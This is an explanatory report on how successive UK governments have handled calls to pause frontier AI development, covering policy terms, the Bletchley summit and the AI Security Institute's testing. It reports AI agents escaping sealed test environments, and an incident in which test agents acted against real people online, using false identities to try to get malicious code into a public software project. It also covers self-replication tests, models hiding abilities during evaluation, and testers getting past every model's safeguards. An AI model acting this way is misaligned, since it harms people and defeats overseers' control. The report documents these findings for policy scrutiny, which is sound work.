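# The United Kingdom government's stance on pausing frontier AI development

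## Pause, moratorium, ban and cap: the terms and the governments concerned

Since 2023 three British governments, under Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have said that advanced artificial intelligence may carry extreme risks, but no public record shows any of them endorsing a halt to its development. The United Kingdom has an unusual place in this debate. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most powerful models. In 2027 it will hold the presidency of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies. Campaigners, scientists and some parliamentarians want ministers to use this position to slow or stop the technology. Their proposals vary widely, so a minister can reject one without ruling out another.

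### Frontier AI, training compute, superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. In November 2026, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI next, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

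Ministers tend to describe these models by what they do. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that they increasingly act on their own, use digital tools and finish long tasks with little human input beyond the initial instructions. He cited AISI tests in which the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is more than a fivefold increase in a year, so any rule based on today's frontier will quickly become outdated.

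A company trains such a model by running a huge quantity of data through a neural network while software adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For language models, a common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Of the six operations per parameter and token, about two are used to make a prediction and four to calculate how to correct it. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a company knows the figure before training starts. But it doesn't directly measure a model's ability, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

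Superintelligence has no such unit. The word usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, but people at Westminster use it in different ways. In a House of Lords question of 3 February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Baroness Berger used it to mean AI that can surpass human capabilities. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, used it for systems that outmatch the country's own safety engineers and security services, resist shutdown and copy themselves. The test in his bill of September 2026 is whether a system has the power to defeat the authorities of the state. A month later Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", as though it were already arriving. A minister's answer about superintelligence is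 hard to interpret without knowing which meaning the minister intended.

### Five measures and one training run

A hypothetical company plans to train a model in a British data centre for 90 days from 1 March. The model has 2 trillion parameters and learns from 50 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb its training takes 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The company expects it to beat every existing model but not to be superintelligent. On day 60 a safety test will show that it can break out of the sealed environment where engineers test it, as an AI agent did in one of the incidents Narayan reported to Parliament.

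A **pause** is a temporary stop to training beyond a stated level of capability or compute. The best-known request for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop for at least six months. If Britain paused training runs above 10²⁶ operations for six months from 1 February, a company could wait until 1 August and then train exactly the model it had planned. Any benefit would have to come from what researchers and lawmakers did in those months. The company could instead rent a data centre abroad and start on time.

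An **international moratorium** prevents developers from moving the run to another state that has signed. It also lasts until a condition is met, such as independent scientists agreeing that developers can control such a model, rather than until a set date. The run does not start on 1 March, and nobody can say when it will. One country can impose a moratorium by its own law, but developers can then still move the run abroad.

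The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a **permanent ban on superintelligence**, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which covers the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. A company could still train and sell a model that falls short of the bill's definition, then begin training the next. The ban would permanently stop only a later run that would produce a superintelligent system. It therefore depends on whether anyone can tell beforehand which run that will be, and it could hardly work without monitoring powers like those in the draft.

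A **compute cap** of 10²⁶ operations makes the planned run unlawful from the outset. The cap has no expiry date and applies whether or not the model is dangerous. A run one-sixth the size is lawful and would finish on day 15. The company can do as many runs of that size as it likes, and as its methods improve, a model trained under the cap may come to match the one it gave up.

A **conditional halt** is a commitment or legal duty to stop developing or releasing a model that crosses a stated danger threshold. Here the imagined company's training run starts on time and stops on day 60. If the engineers never run the test, or the threshold is too high, training finishes on schedule. AISI did something similar on a small scale in 2026. Narayan told Parliament that after an incident in its own testing, AISI stopped all relevant activity and investigated. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin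 and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let a regulator block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Under such a rule, the company could finish training and would have to stop only at release.

Sobel has also proposed a "kill switch", a power to shut down dangerous AI. That acts later still, on a system already running.

The company would be at work as planned on 1 March under a ban on superintelligence or a conditional halt, but a pause, a moratorium or a cap would leave it idle, abroad or training a much smaller model. A government can therefore sincerely support a limit that sounds severe but stops no work already in progress.

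### The governments and their ministers

Sunak, a Conservative, governed until Labour won the general election of July 2024 under Starmer. Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026.

| Prime minister | In office | Departments responsible for AI | Heads of department | AI minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | October 2022 to July 2024 | Science, Innovation and Technology (from February 2023) | Michelle Donelan | Viscount Camrose |
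| Keir Starmer | July 2024 to July 2026 | Science, Innovation and Technology | Peter Kyle; Liz Kendall from September 2025 | Feryal Clark; Kanishka Narayan from September 2025 |
| Andy Burnham | Since 20 July 2026 | Cabinet Office; Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Louise Haigh; Jonathan Reynolds | Kanishka Narayan, attending Cabinet |

Burnham abolished the science and technology department. Most of its work went to Reynolds's enlarged business department, as The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* reported, while online safety and digital duties moved elsewhere. Narayan, previously a junior minister for both AI and online safety, kept only the AI brief. Sifted's *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026) noted earlier criticism that his remit had been too wide.

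The government's list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), records him as attending Cabinet rather than as a member. In July he called his seat a sign of Burnham's commitment to AI's importance, but in his October speech he tied it to the duty to keep the country safe.

Narayan's job is now split between two departments. His official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, places AISI and AI strategy in the Cabinet Office. AI policy, semiconductors and the AI Growth Zones (areas the government has chosen for data centres) sit in the business department. He therefore receives the evidence of danger through the Cabinet Office and the case for building through the business department. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Burnham, added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. This gives him a direct role in settling any conflict between the two departments.

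### How a British government states a position

British ministers speak under collective responsibility, so what one of them says officially commits the rest until somebody corrects it. Even a junior minister's answer is therefore evidence of government policy, though its strength depends on the form of the answer.

The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament, usually once a year. The government writes it, the monarch reads it out, and it lists the laws that ministers intend to bring. The published text of *The King's Speech* (2024) gives the title of each planned bill in brackets after the sentence announcing it, so a reader can tell a bill from a general aim. A named bill is a serious promise, because the Commons votes on the programme and a defeat would put the government's survival in doubt. A bill's absence is much weaker evidence of the government's plans, because ministers may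 introduce bills that the speech never mentioned, according to *King's Speech* by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. There was no speech in 2025, and the institute gave 13 May 2026 as the date of the next. That was about ten weeks before Burnham took office, so a bill's absence from that speech is better evidence of Starmer's plans than of Burnham's.

A white paper sets out a government's proposals and the reasons for them, often ahead of a bill. Ministers may drop the proposals, and later governments are not bound by them. Sunak's government published a white paper on AI in March 2023, which is a good source for its arguments.

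UK Parliament's *Written questions, answers and statements* describes written statements as a way to put the government's day-to-day business on the official record. Ministers volunteer these statements, so they show what a minister chose to report. In his statement of 7 September 2026, Narayan described AI agents breaking out of their limits, warned of a significant risk to public safety if capabilities outran control, and listed spending on defences. He did not mention pausing development.

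Parliamentary questions let MPs and peers choose the subject that the government addresses. Any member may submit one in writing, and by convention an MP can expect an answer to an ordinary written question within seven days, according to UK Parliament's *Written questions and answers*. Alex Burghart, an opposition frontbencher, told a parliamentary committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that he and his colleagues use written questions to get the government to state its policy. The minister is personally accountable for the reply, as the Leader of the House of Lords stressed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2015). Written answers are therefore short and carefully worded, which makes them a dependable record of the official line. An answer may still not address the question, and the member then has to raise the matter again, for instance on the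 floor of the House, one of the remedies that the Leader of the Commons, Alan Campbell (2025), suggested to MPs in *Written Questions*. Oral answers can be more revealing because they allow immediate follow-up questions, but their wording deserves less weight when it is improvised.

Bills from members who are not ministers put more pressure on the government. Each session, a lottery gives twenty MPs the right to introduce one, and others can present a bill without debate. According to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Bills*, the ten-minute rule lets a backbencher argue for a new law for up to ten minutes. An opponent may reply, and the House then decides whether the bill can be introduced. Sobel used this procedure on 8 September 2026.

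A ten-minute-rule bill rarely becomes law. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays in a year-long session for all private members' bills, and usually only the first two or three on a day's list have much prospect of debate. An opponent can keep talking until time runs out at 2.30 p.m., and supporters need a hundred votes to cut the speech short. A single objection then stops any bill that the House has not reached. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* counts more than 2,500 such bills introduced across both Houses between 2010 and 2024. Only 110 became law, and five of those were ten-minute-rule bills. The Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022) treats the ten-minute rule mainly as a way to start a debate and test the opinion of the House.

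Under the civil service's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the government must agree a position on every private member's bill listed for a given Friday, even if the House is unlikely to reach it. It may support or oppose the bill, or stay neutral in rare cases such as matters of conscience. A minister who wants to oppose must make a strong case to the Cabinet committee in charge of legislation, and bad drafting alone is not reason enough. Opposition is therefore a reasoned collective decision, which makes it firmer evidence of the government's stance than a remark in a speech. However, a department in doubt will find it easier to oppose a bill than to support it. A letter opposing a bill goes to the committee for information only, while support needs a set of legal and policy papers and clearance from two committees, requested at least a month ahead.

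### Refusing, declining to discuss, and not having been asked

Ministers refuse a halt when someone proposes one and they say no. The government refused Sobel's bill, saying it was not the right approach, as *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported a week after Sobel introduced the bill.

A government can instead decline to discuss a pause. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the AI minister about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This wording does not commit the government to any intervention or rule any out, and it leaves unclear whether a pause is under consideration.

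Ministers have sometimes given no view on a ban because the question did not call for one. In the Lords, Baroness Berger first asked when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the country. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, and pointed to AISI's work on assessing the risks. It would be unfair to count his reply as a refusal of a ban.

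A refusal also applies only to the measure proposed. Ministers who reject a permanent ban on superintelligence have not necessarily rejected a six-month pause, and the imagined company could have started its run on 1 March even if they had accepted the ban.

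## Extinction risk without a halt: the Sunak government and the Bletchley summit

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak repeated a warning that AI might cause human extinction, yet his government never backed a pause in AI development. A government can believe in a danger and still think it is too early to design a halt well, or that rivals would ignore one. Sunak relied mostly on the argument about timing. His security minister, Tom Tugendhat, argued that nobody could stop the technology anyway.

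### A white paper and a letter in the same week

The government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023. It proposed that existing regulators govern the use of AI rather than its development, and none would have the job of approving training runs. The Information Commissioner, for instance, would enforce data protection law against AI companies, and the medicines regulator would oversee AI in healthcare. Ministers offered these regulators shared principles, such as safety, fairness and accountability, and promised a central team to watch for new risks.

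The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March. But it made news a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported it on the day the white paper came out, so the white paper can hardly have been a reply. The signatories wanted the six-month pause to apply to systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to be "public and verifiable", and to cover all the key developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. According to Fortune, they also called for liability rules, more public money for safety research and new regulators dedicated to AI.

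The next day, an MP asked the science department for its response to the FLI letter, and Paul Scully, a junior minister, replied on 17 April. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) said that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were genuine and that some researchers cited in the letter had apparently raised concerns. He added that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government", but described the planned risk-monitoring work as "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter". He did not say whether the government wanted a pause.

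This answer was weak. Doubtful signatures have no bearing on whether a pause is a good idea, and the letter did address governments, asking them to impose a moratorium if the laboratories failed to act. The letter and the white paper also had less in common than Scully implied, because the signatories wanted new AI regulators while the white paper relied on existing ones.

A peer asked more specifically whether Britain would work with partners on the UN Security Council to pause advanced AI for six months. In its answer, available from UK Parliament, the Foreign Office praised international collaboration and repeated that the letter did not target any government. It did not mention the Security Council or a pause.

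Tugendhat was blunter in *Security Minister CYBERUK speech*, telling a cyber security conference in Belfast that April that he understood why people wanted to stop AI development altogether, but "the genie won't go back in the bottle". He suggested that a law against AI would be like a law against maths, compared the idea to the legend of King Canute ordering the tide to turn back, and named China as a strong rival. He also thought it essential that people be confident of controlling artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as a person in all areas) by the time anyone built it, but didn't say what should happen if they were not. He was rejecting a complete stop, which goes much further than a six-month delay for models beyond GPT-4.

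### From Downing Street to the Royal Society

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Downing Street's account listed the risks they discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", but did not indicate who had raised the last. They also discussed voluntary steps the laboratories were considering and ways for countries to work together.

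By July ministers were willing to discuss controls on development itself. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2023), a transcript of his session with senior MPs, Sunak sorted the dangers into four groups: social and economic disruption, misuse, models that can act in the real world, and "capability overhangs", meaning abilities that a model has before anyone discovers them. He connected these hidden abilities to existential risk because so little was known about what the models might be able to do.

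An MP then asked what the science department was doing about the reporting and licensing of large training runs, which Sunak had discussed with the committee. In a second answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) confirmed on 20 July that such new measures were among the options, but said the government must rigorously evaluate any proposal before adopting it. A licensing authority can refuse a licence, so in the summer of 2023 the government had not ruled out the sort of legal power that a pause or a compute cap would need.

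Sunak gave his main speech on the subject at the Royal Society on 26 October, six days before the summit. The government had published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI that week, and Sunak said it was also releasing an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak (2023) summarised the findings in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, saying that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that terrorists and criminals could use it to do more harm, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but said this was not something to lose sleep over yet.

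Sunak's policy was "not to rush to regulate". He said a presumption in favour of innovation was a point of principle, and that nobody could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He made the same point when journalists questioned him afterwards, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. Instead of a law, he announced AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to build on a taskforce that already had £100 million. He said companies should not be "marking their own homework", and the goal was to ensure AI systems were safe before release.

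Sunak saw the problem much as supporters of a pause did. He said that developers did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they had an incentive to build the best models fastest. But he proposed only to inspect the models they built. He offered no measures to slow development and did not mention a pause.

### What governments and companies signed

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the European Union on the first day.

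*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) states that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, but does not use the word "extinction". Its signatories listed cyber security, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern, and accepted that people did not fully understand what the models could do.

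The commitments were mild, and no signatory agreed to stop, delay or cap AI development. Governments agreed to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them. Each would develop its own risk-based policies, which might differ with national circumstances and could include safety tests and more openness from developers. They would support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They also agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, wording close to the Sunak government's own. The governments said that developers of the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

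Even these promises are not binding. At a committee hearing on 8 November, the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented Sunak in the summit negotiations, whether the declaration was binding. Clifford replied that it was a communiqué and not a treaty (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2023).

A smaller group reached the agreement on testing on the second day: ten countries, the European Union and nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023), they accepted that new models should be assessed for dangerous abilities before and after release. Governments would build their capacity to test and, where it was safe, share the results with other countries where a model was due for release. Companies agreed to let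 their next models be tested independently.

China did not take part. Clifford told MPs there had been no disagreement, and that Britain had always meant to keep this session for like-minded countries. He said that Chinese and Western developers did not serve each other's markets, and that such intrusive testing depended on long-standing security ties.

The testing agreement has two gaps that limit its use as a substitute for a pause. It sets no consequence for failing a test, so a company that received an alarming result had made no promise to withhold the model. And Clifford told Butler that the companies could, in theory, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had signed in good faith. Testing could also come too late. Clifford described testing before release and for the most extreme risks, so a company could already have finished training when the testers began.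 The imagined British company, whose model would escape its sealed environment on day 60 of training, could have kept every promise made at Bletchley and still not have discovered the danger in time.

### Whether anyone proposed a moratorium

*AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK Government, 2023) summarises the eight discussions held on the first day. None of the topics set for these sessions included a pause, although the session on national policy did list licensing. But the summary of the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, says that stronger action in the near term might include tighter limits on parts of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause". This would let people enjoy the benefits of existing AI while researchers worked on safety. The summary adds that success would depend on compliance and on whether governments could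 keep "bad actors" from getting round the rules.

The sentence is heavily hedged and doesn't identify who suggested a pause or how many people agreed. Britain published it as chair of the summit, with a note that it was not government policy. DW's *AI* also reported that closed sessions had discussed pausing the next generation of frontier models, but it cited the government's summary, so it is not independent confirmation.

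Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, chaired one discussion, in which participants debated how far developers should increase their models' capabilities and whether the increase was inevitable. On this question, they agreed only that everyone must prepare for the risks. They also concluded that company policies did not remove the need for governments "to set standards and regulate".

The pause had gone by the second day. It does not appear in the second day's summaries, also headed *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK Government, 2023), which cover three ministerial sessions. Nor is it in *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023), where Britain listed eight "more ambitious policies" for later summits to take up. Some of those would have gone a long way:

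- Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course".
- Governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, and make it pass through "gates" before release.
- Governments might also test models early in a training run.

The gates amount to a conditional halt on release. Tests during training could have supported a conditional halt on development if they had been backed by a legal duty. But nobody at Bletchley turned either idea into a commitment.

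The published record contains no formal proposal for a moratorium and no vote against one. At least one group discussed a pause, and its chair treated it as a serious possibility in the summary of the session. The hosts then left it off the list of ideas to carry forward. The summaries don't show whether they did so because participants lacked interest or because ministers were reluctant. Clifford declined to give MPs details of the closed sessions. When they asked which subjects had been hardest to agree on, he named open-source models, how broadly to define safety, and the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, but did not mention a pause.

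### The case against a halt

Sunak, his ministers and his advisers never assembled their reasons into one argument. Put together, the reasons run roughly like this:

1. The danger of extinction is serious but uncertain, and it is not immediate.
2. A good law needs an understanding of the technology that governments do not yet have.
3. Testing by the state will supply that understanding, and companies will allow it.
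4. Nobody could enforce a halt.
5. The government should therefore test models now, legislate later and not seek a halt.

Experts disagreed about the risk. Sunak noted that some of them thought humanity would never lose control of AI. In September 2023, a witness told a Lords committee that "there is no form of universal intelligence that can ever dominate". The group at Bletchley that discussed loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule it out for future ones.

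A small chance of an enormous loss can still justify an expensive precaution. If a six-month pause lowered the probability of extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 of the eight billion people alive on average, before counting future generations. The one in 10,000 is invented, and the true figure could be zero if developers ignored the pause or used the six months to stockpile chips. The case for a pause therefore depends on how far it would change the odds of extinction, which depends heavily on enforcement.

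Donelan called loss of control the biggest concern but said that "there are several stages before that", according to LBC's *‘Terminator-style’ loss of control is biggest AI risk, Technology Secretary says* (2023). If she was right, the government could wait for an early stage and act then. But the early stages might go unnoticed. People at the summit expected AI's abilities to keep surprising them, and Clifford told MPs that even developers could not predict what their next models would be able to do.

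On the day Sunak gave his speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised the idea that governments should understand AI before they legislate on it. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called it "overly bleak" and said that it ignored a great deal of research into how AI works and what harm it does. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), his colleague Ana Valdivia said that the summit's own summaries showed why Britain needed regulation.

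Mittelstadt's objection works better for present harms, such as bias, than for extinction, where Sunak was right that scientists knew little. But ignorance is also the main reason people give for wanting a pause. A government does not need to know how a model works to stop training runs above a certain size for six months, and the letter's signatories wanted laboratories to spend those months writing shared safety rules. A government can also put the burden of proof on developers, barring them from releasing a model they cannot show is safe. Participants in a Bletchley session chaired by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought developers should bear that burden. Sunak's point is a good reason not to write detailed permanent rules, but a much weaker argument against a temporary pause.

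In the November hearing, Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the King's Speech had left out the narrow AI bill her committee had recommended. Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technology, replied that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. This is a reasonable test for the uses of AI that those regulators cover. But Mian had told the same hearing that "the gap has been on the safety side", which was why the government was investing in testing. No existing regulator was responsible for overseeing frontier training runs, so none was likely to report that it lacked the power to stop one.

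Donelan gave another reason. The Inverness Courier's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary* reported that she told the Commons Britain would "absolutely" bring forward a law, but that the government could not wait a year for it to pass. This supports voluntary testing in the meantime, but it is a poor reason to delay the bill, because the longer a law takes to pass, the earlier ministers need to start.

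Clifford made a good case for government testers. He told MPs that companies could not properly check for dangers such as help with biological weapons because they lacked the state's secret knowledge of those threats. He also expected OpenAI to be under heavy commercial pressure to release its next model early. It had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no serious competitor at the time.

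That pressure also makes it harder to rely on the companies' goodwill. A firm with rivals has the most to lose from delaying a release when a test gives it reason to delay. The tests might also miss something. According to a University of Cambridge commentary, people sometimes discovered new abilities only months after a model's release, and it was doubtful that even the most careful companies were doing enough.

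Clifford pointed out that three leading laboratories had agreed to give the government access to their models, with the detailed terms still under negotiation. He said testers did not need a model's weights, or parameters, because they could examine it in the form the public would use. When an MP asked in spring 2024 why the government had been slow to put safeguards on the most advanced models, Donelan called this "absolute tosh" and cited the summits and the institute's testing, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions*. Neither explained what the government would do if a company received a bad result and released the model anyway.

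Clifford described a far more concentrated industry than Tugendhat's remark about laws against maths implies, since the remark makes AI sound like something anyone could build in private. Clifford said GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the next models to have 10 to 100 times as much investment behind them. Only a very small number of companies could pay for that, and all those with models on that scale were in the United States, London or China. An inspector enforcing limits on AI could plausibly keep track of so few companies. Nine of the leading developers sent representatives to the same session at Bletchley.

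The main difficulty with a pause is China. Musk had signed the letter asking for one, but in his conversation with Sunak on 2 November he said that safety commitments would be "pointless" without China, because it would "just jump into the lead". The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023), which reported these remarks, also noted that critics suspected Musk had wanted a pause so that he could catch up with OpenAI. Clifford thought China was unlikely ever to accept the same testing regime as the West, but he said its existing AI rules were much stricter than any Western country's, though partly because of censorship. This weakens the assumption that Chinese developers would have raced ahead without restraint, though it does not show that China would have joined a pause.

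Tugendhat was right that Britain could not have halted frontier AI alone, since most of the leading companies were abroad. This was the government's best reason for not imposing a pause by its own law, but it does not explain why Britain, as host of the summit, did not put an international pause on the agenda and find out who would accept one. The testing agreement had no means of enforcement either, yet ministers considered it worth having. They could fairly reply that companies are more likely to keep a promise to allow tests, which burden them far less than six months without training.

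### Binding rules, but later

Donelan stuck to this position over the winter. She told MPs on 13 December that the government would not legislate on AI until the timing was right, according to Computer Weekly. The science committee had warned in August that Britain could be "left behind" by other countries' laws. In early 2024 the chair of a Lords committee suggested to Donelan that the government's emphasis had moved from innovation to safety. She disagreed, saying in evidence published by UK Parliament that the whole point of dealing with the risks was to be able to "seize the opportunities".

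The government published its response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024. It kept regulation at the point of use for most AI and promised £10 million to help regulators build their expertise. It went further than Sunak had in October on the most capable general-purpose models. The government accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once understanding of the risks had matured, and considered what binding duties on the developers of such models might look like.

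It also set conditions for binding measures. Ministers would consider them if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and they had found targeted measures that would reduce the risk. They would legislate only if they doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the problem. They also had to be confident that a law would not unduly hold back innovation or competition.

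Ministers had to be satisfied on all of these points, so doubt about any one was enough to justify waiting. The conditions also required evidence, before Parliament acted, that voluntary safeguards were falling short. That order is sensible for harms that a country can survive and learn from, but not for extinction, the danger Sunak had described at the Royal Society. The response set no deadline for deciding whether the conditions had been met, and in July 2024 Sunak lost office to a Labour Party that had promised a law.

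## Testing in place of a pause: the AI Security Institute and voluntary commitments

Labour kept Sunak's testing institute, AISI, when it took office in July 2024. The new government passed no law on frontier models, so AISI remained its main safeguard against the dangers that lead others to call for a pause. Supporters of a pause want to stop every large training run because nobody can tell beforehand which model will be dangerous. Testing is less disruptive because only the models found to be dangerous need to be stopped. But it works only if the testers get the model in time and recognise the danger, and if somebody then holds the model back.

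### How AISI tests a model

AISI has to ask companies for access to their models, because no British law requires them to provide it. In October 2025 an MP asked about making tests before release compulsory, and Narayan replied that AISI tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". By then it had tested more than 30 models.

Some developers give AISI access that the public doesn't have, letting it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests so that testers can see what the model can do without them. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 on work with AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen their safeguards.

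The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how the institute tests models. Testers examine a model's skill at hacking, chemistry and biology, and whether it could copy itself to other computers or hide its abilities during a test. They also try to break its safeguards and study its effects on users. The simplest tests are sets of questions that software marks. In harder tests, an AI agent attacks a simulated computer network, or specialists try to trick the model into helping with something forbidden. The institute usually runs each task ten times per model.

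The AI Security Institute also measures how much a model helps people. In one study, non-experts planned a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those with the models.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led a team at OpenAI. She has also advised the prime minister on AI, so the institute's findings can reach Downing Street quickly.

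The company gets the results so that it can improve its safeguards. Narayan explained in July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), that AISI also shares what it learns with the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which use it to protect essential services. The government tells the public less. When asked in a parliamentary question in January 2026 which other companies had given AISI early access, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3, Narayan refused to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities.

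If the results are bad, the company decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. At the July hearing Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested that Britain could not prevent a release. Narayan replied, "We cannot stop those models," and added that Britain could not stop powerful Chinese models either and had to become more resilient instead.

AISI therefore has no power to halt frontier AI development, and ministers do not claim that it does. When asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan said that AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions.

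### What the tests have found

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect much time to prepare. The table combines results from the trends report with two updates, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and its July 2026 study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| What AISI measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
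| Success at apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Success at software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success in self-replication tests | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |
| Time for the length of cyber tasks to double | 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) |
| Lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models in cyber | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (a model from June 2026) |

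Narayan rounded the 4.7-month estimate to five months when he cited it to Parliament. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend. The self-replication results were less alarming than the table suggests, because the tests were simplified and AISI had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted. Safeguards had also improved. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the later of two models released six months apart. But AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

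If a company withheld a closed model because of its hacking ability, an open-weight model, which anyone could download, might match it within four to seven months. That is roughly as long as the pause the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for. Defenders could do a lot in that time, but a rule that covered only closed models would not give them more time.

AISI is also struggling to keep up with the models it tests. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six cyber tasks that AISI expected to take a human expert more than eight hours, so the tasks could not measure the limit of its abilities. It did so even though AISI had limited how much text the model could process, partly to keep scores low enough to compare. After its pre-release tests, AISI received a newer version of the model, which performed better and was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network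 attacks. A reassuring result may therefore not hold for the version that people eventually use.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, during the institute's own tests in July 2026, AI agents mostly running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond a cyber exercise and acted against real people and organisations online. One agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI has found no resulting harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, three days after the behaviour began.

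AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as was common in such tests, but had no system for monitoring the runs live. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding live monitoring. In his September statement, Narayan said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this and the summer's other incidents. This was an awkward admission for AISI, which was supposed to be setting the standard for such work.

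The incident revealed behaviour that AISI said it had not anticipated. Finding such behaviour is one purpose of testing, but this discovery came late. In June a minister had told the Lords, according to Hansard, that AISI had used early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to identify risks before their release. Those early tests evidently did not prepare AISI for what Mythos 5 did a few weeks later.

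### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

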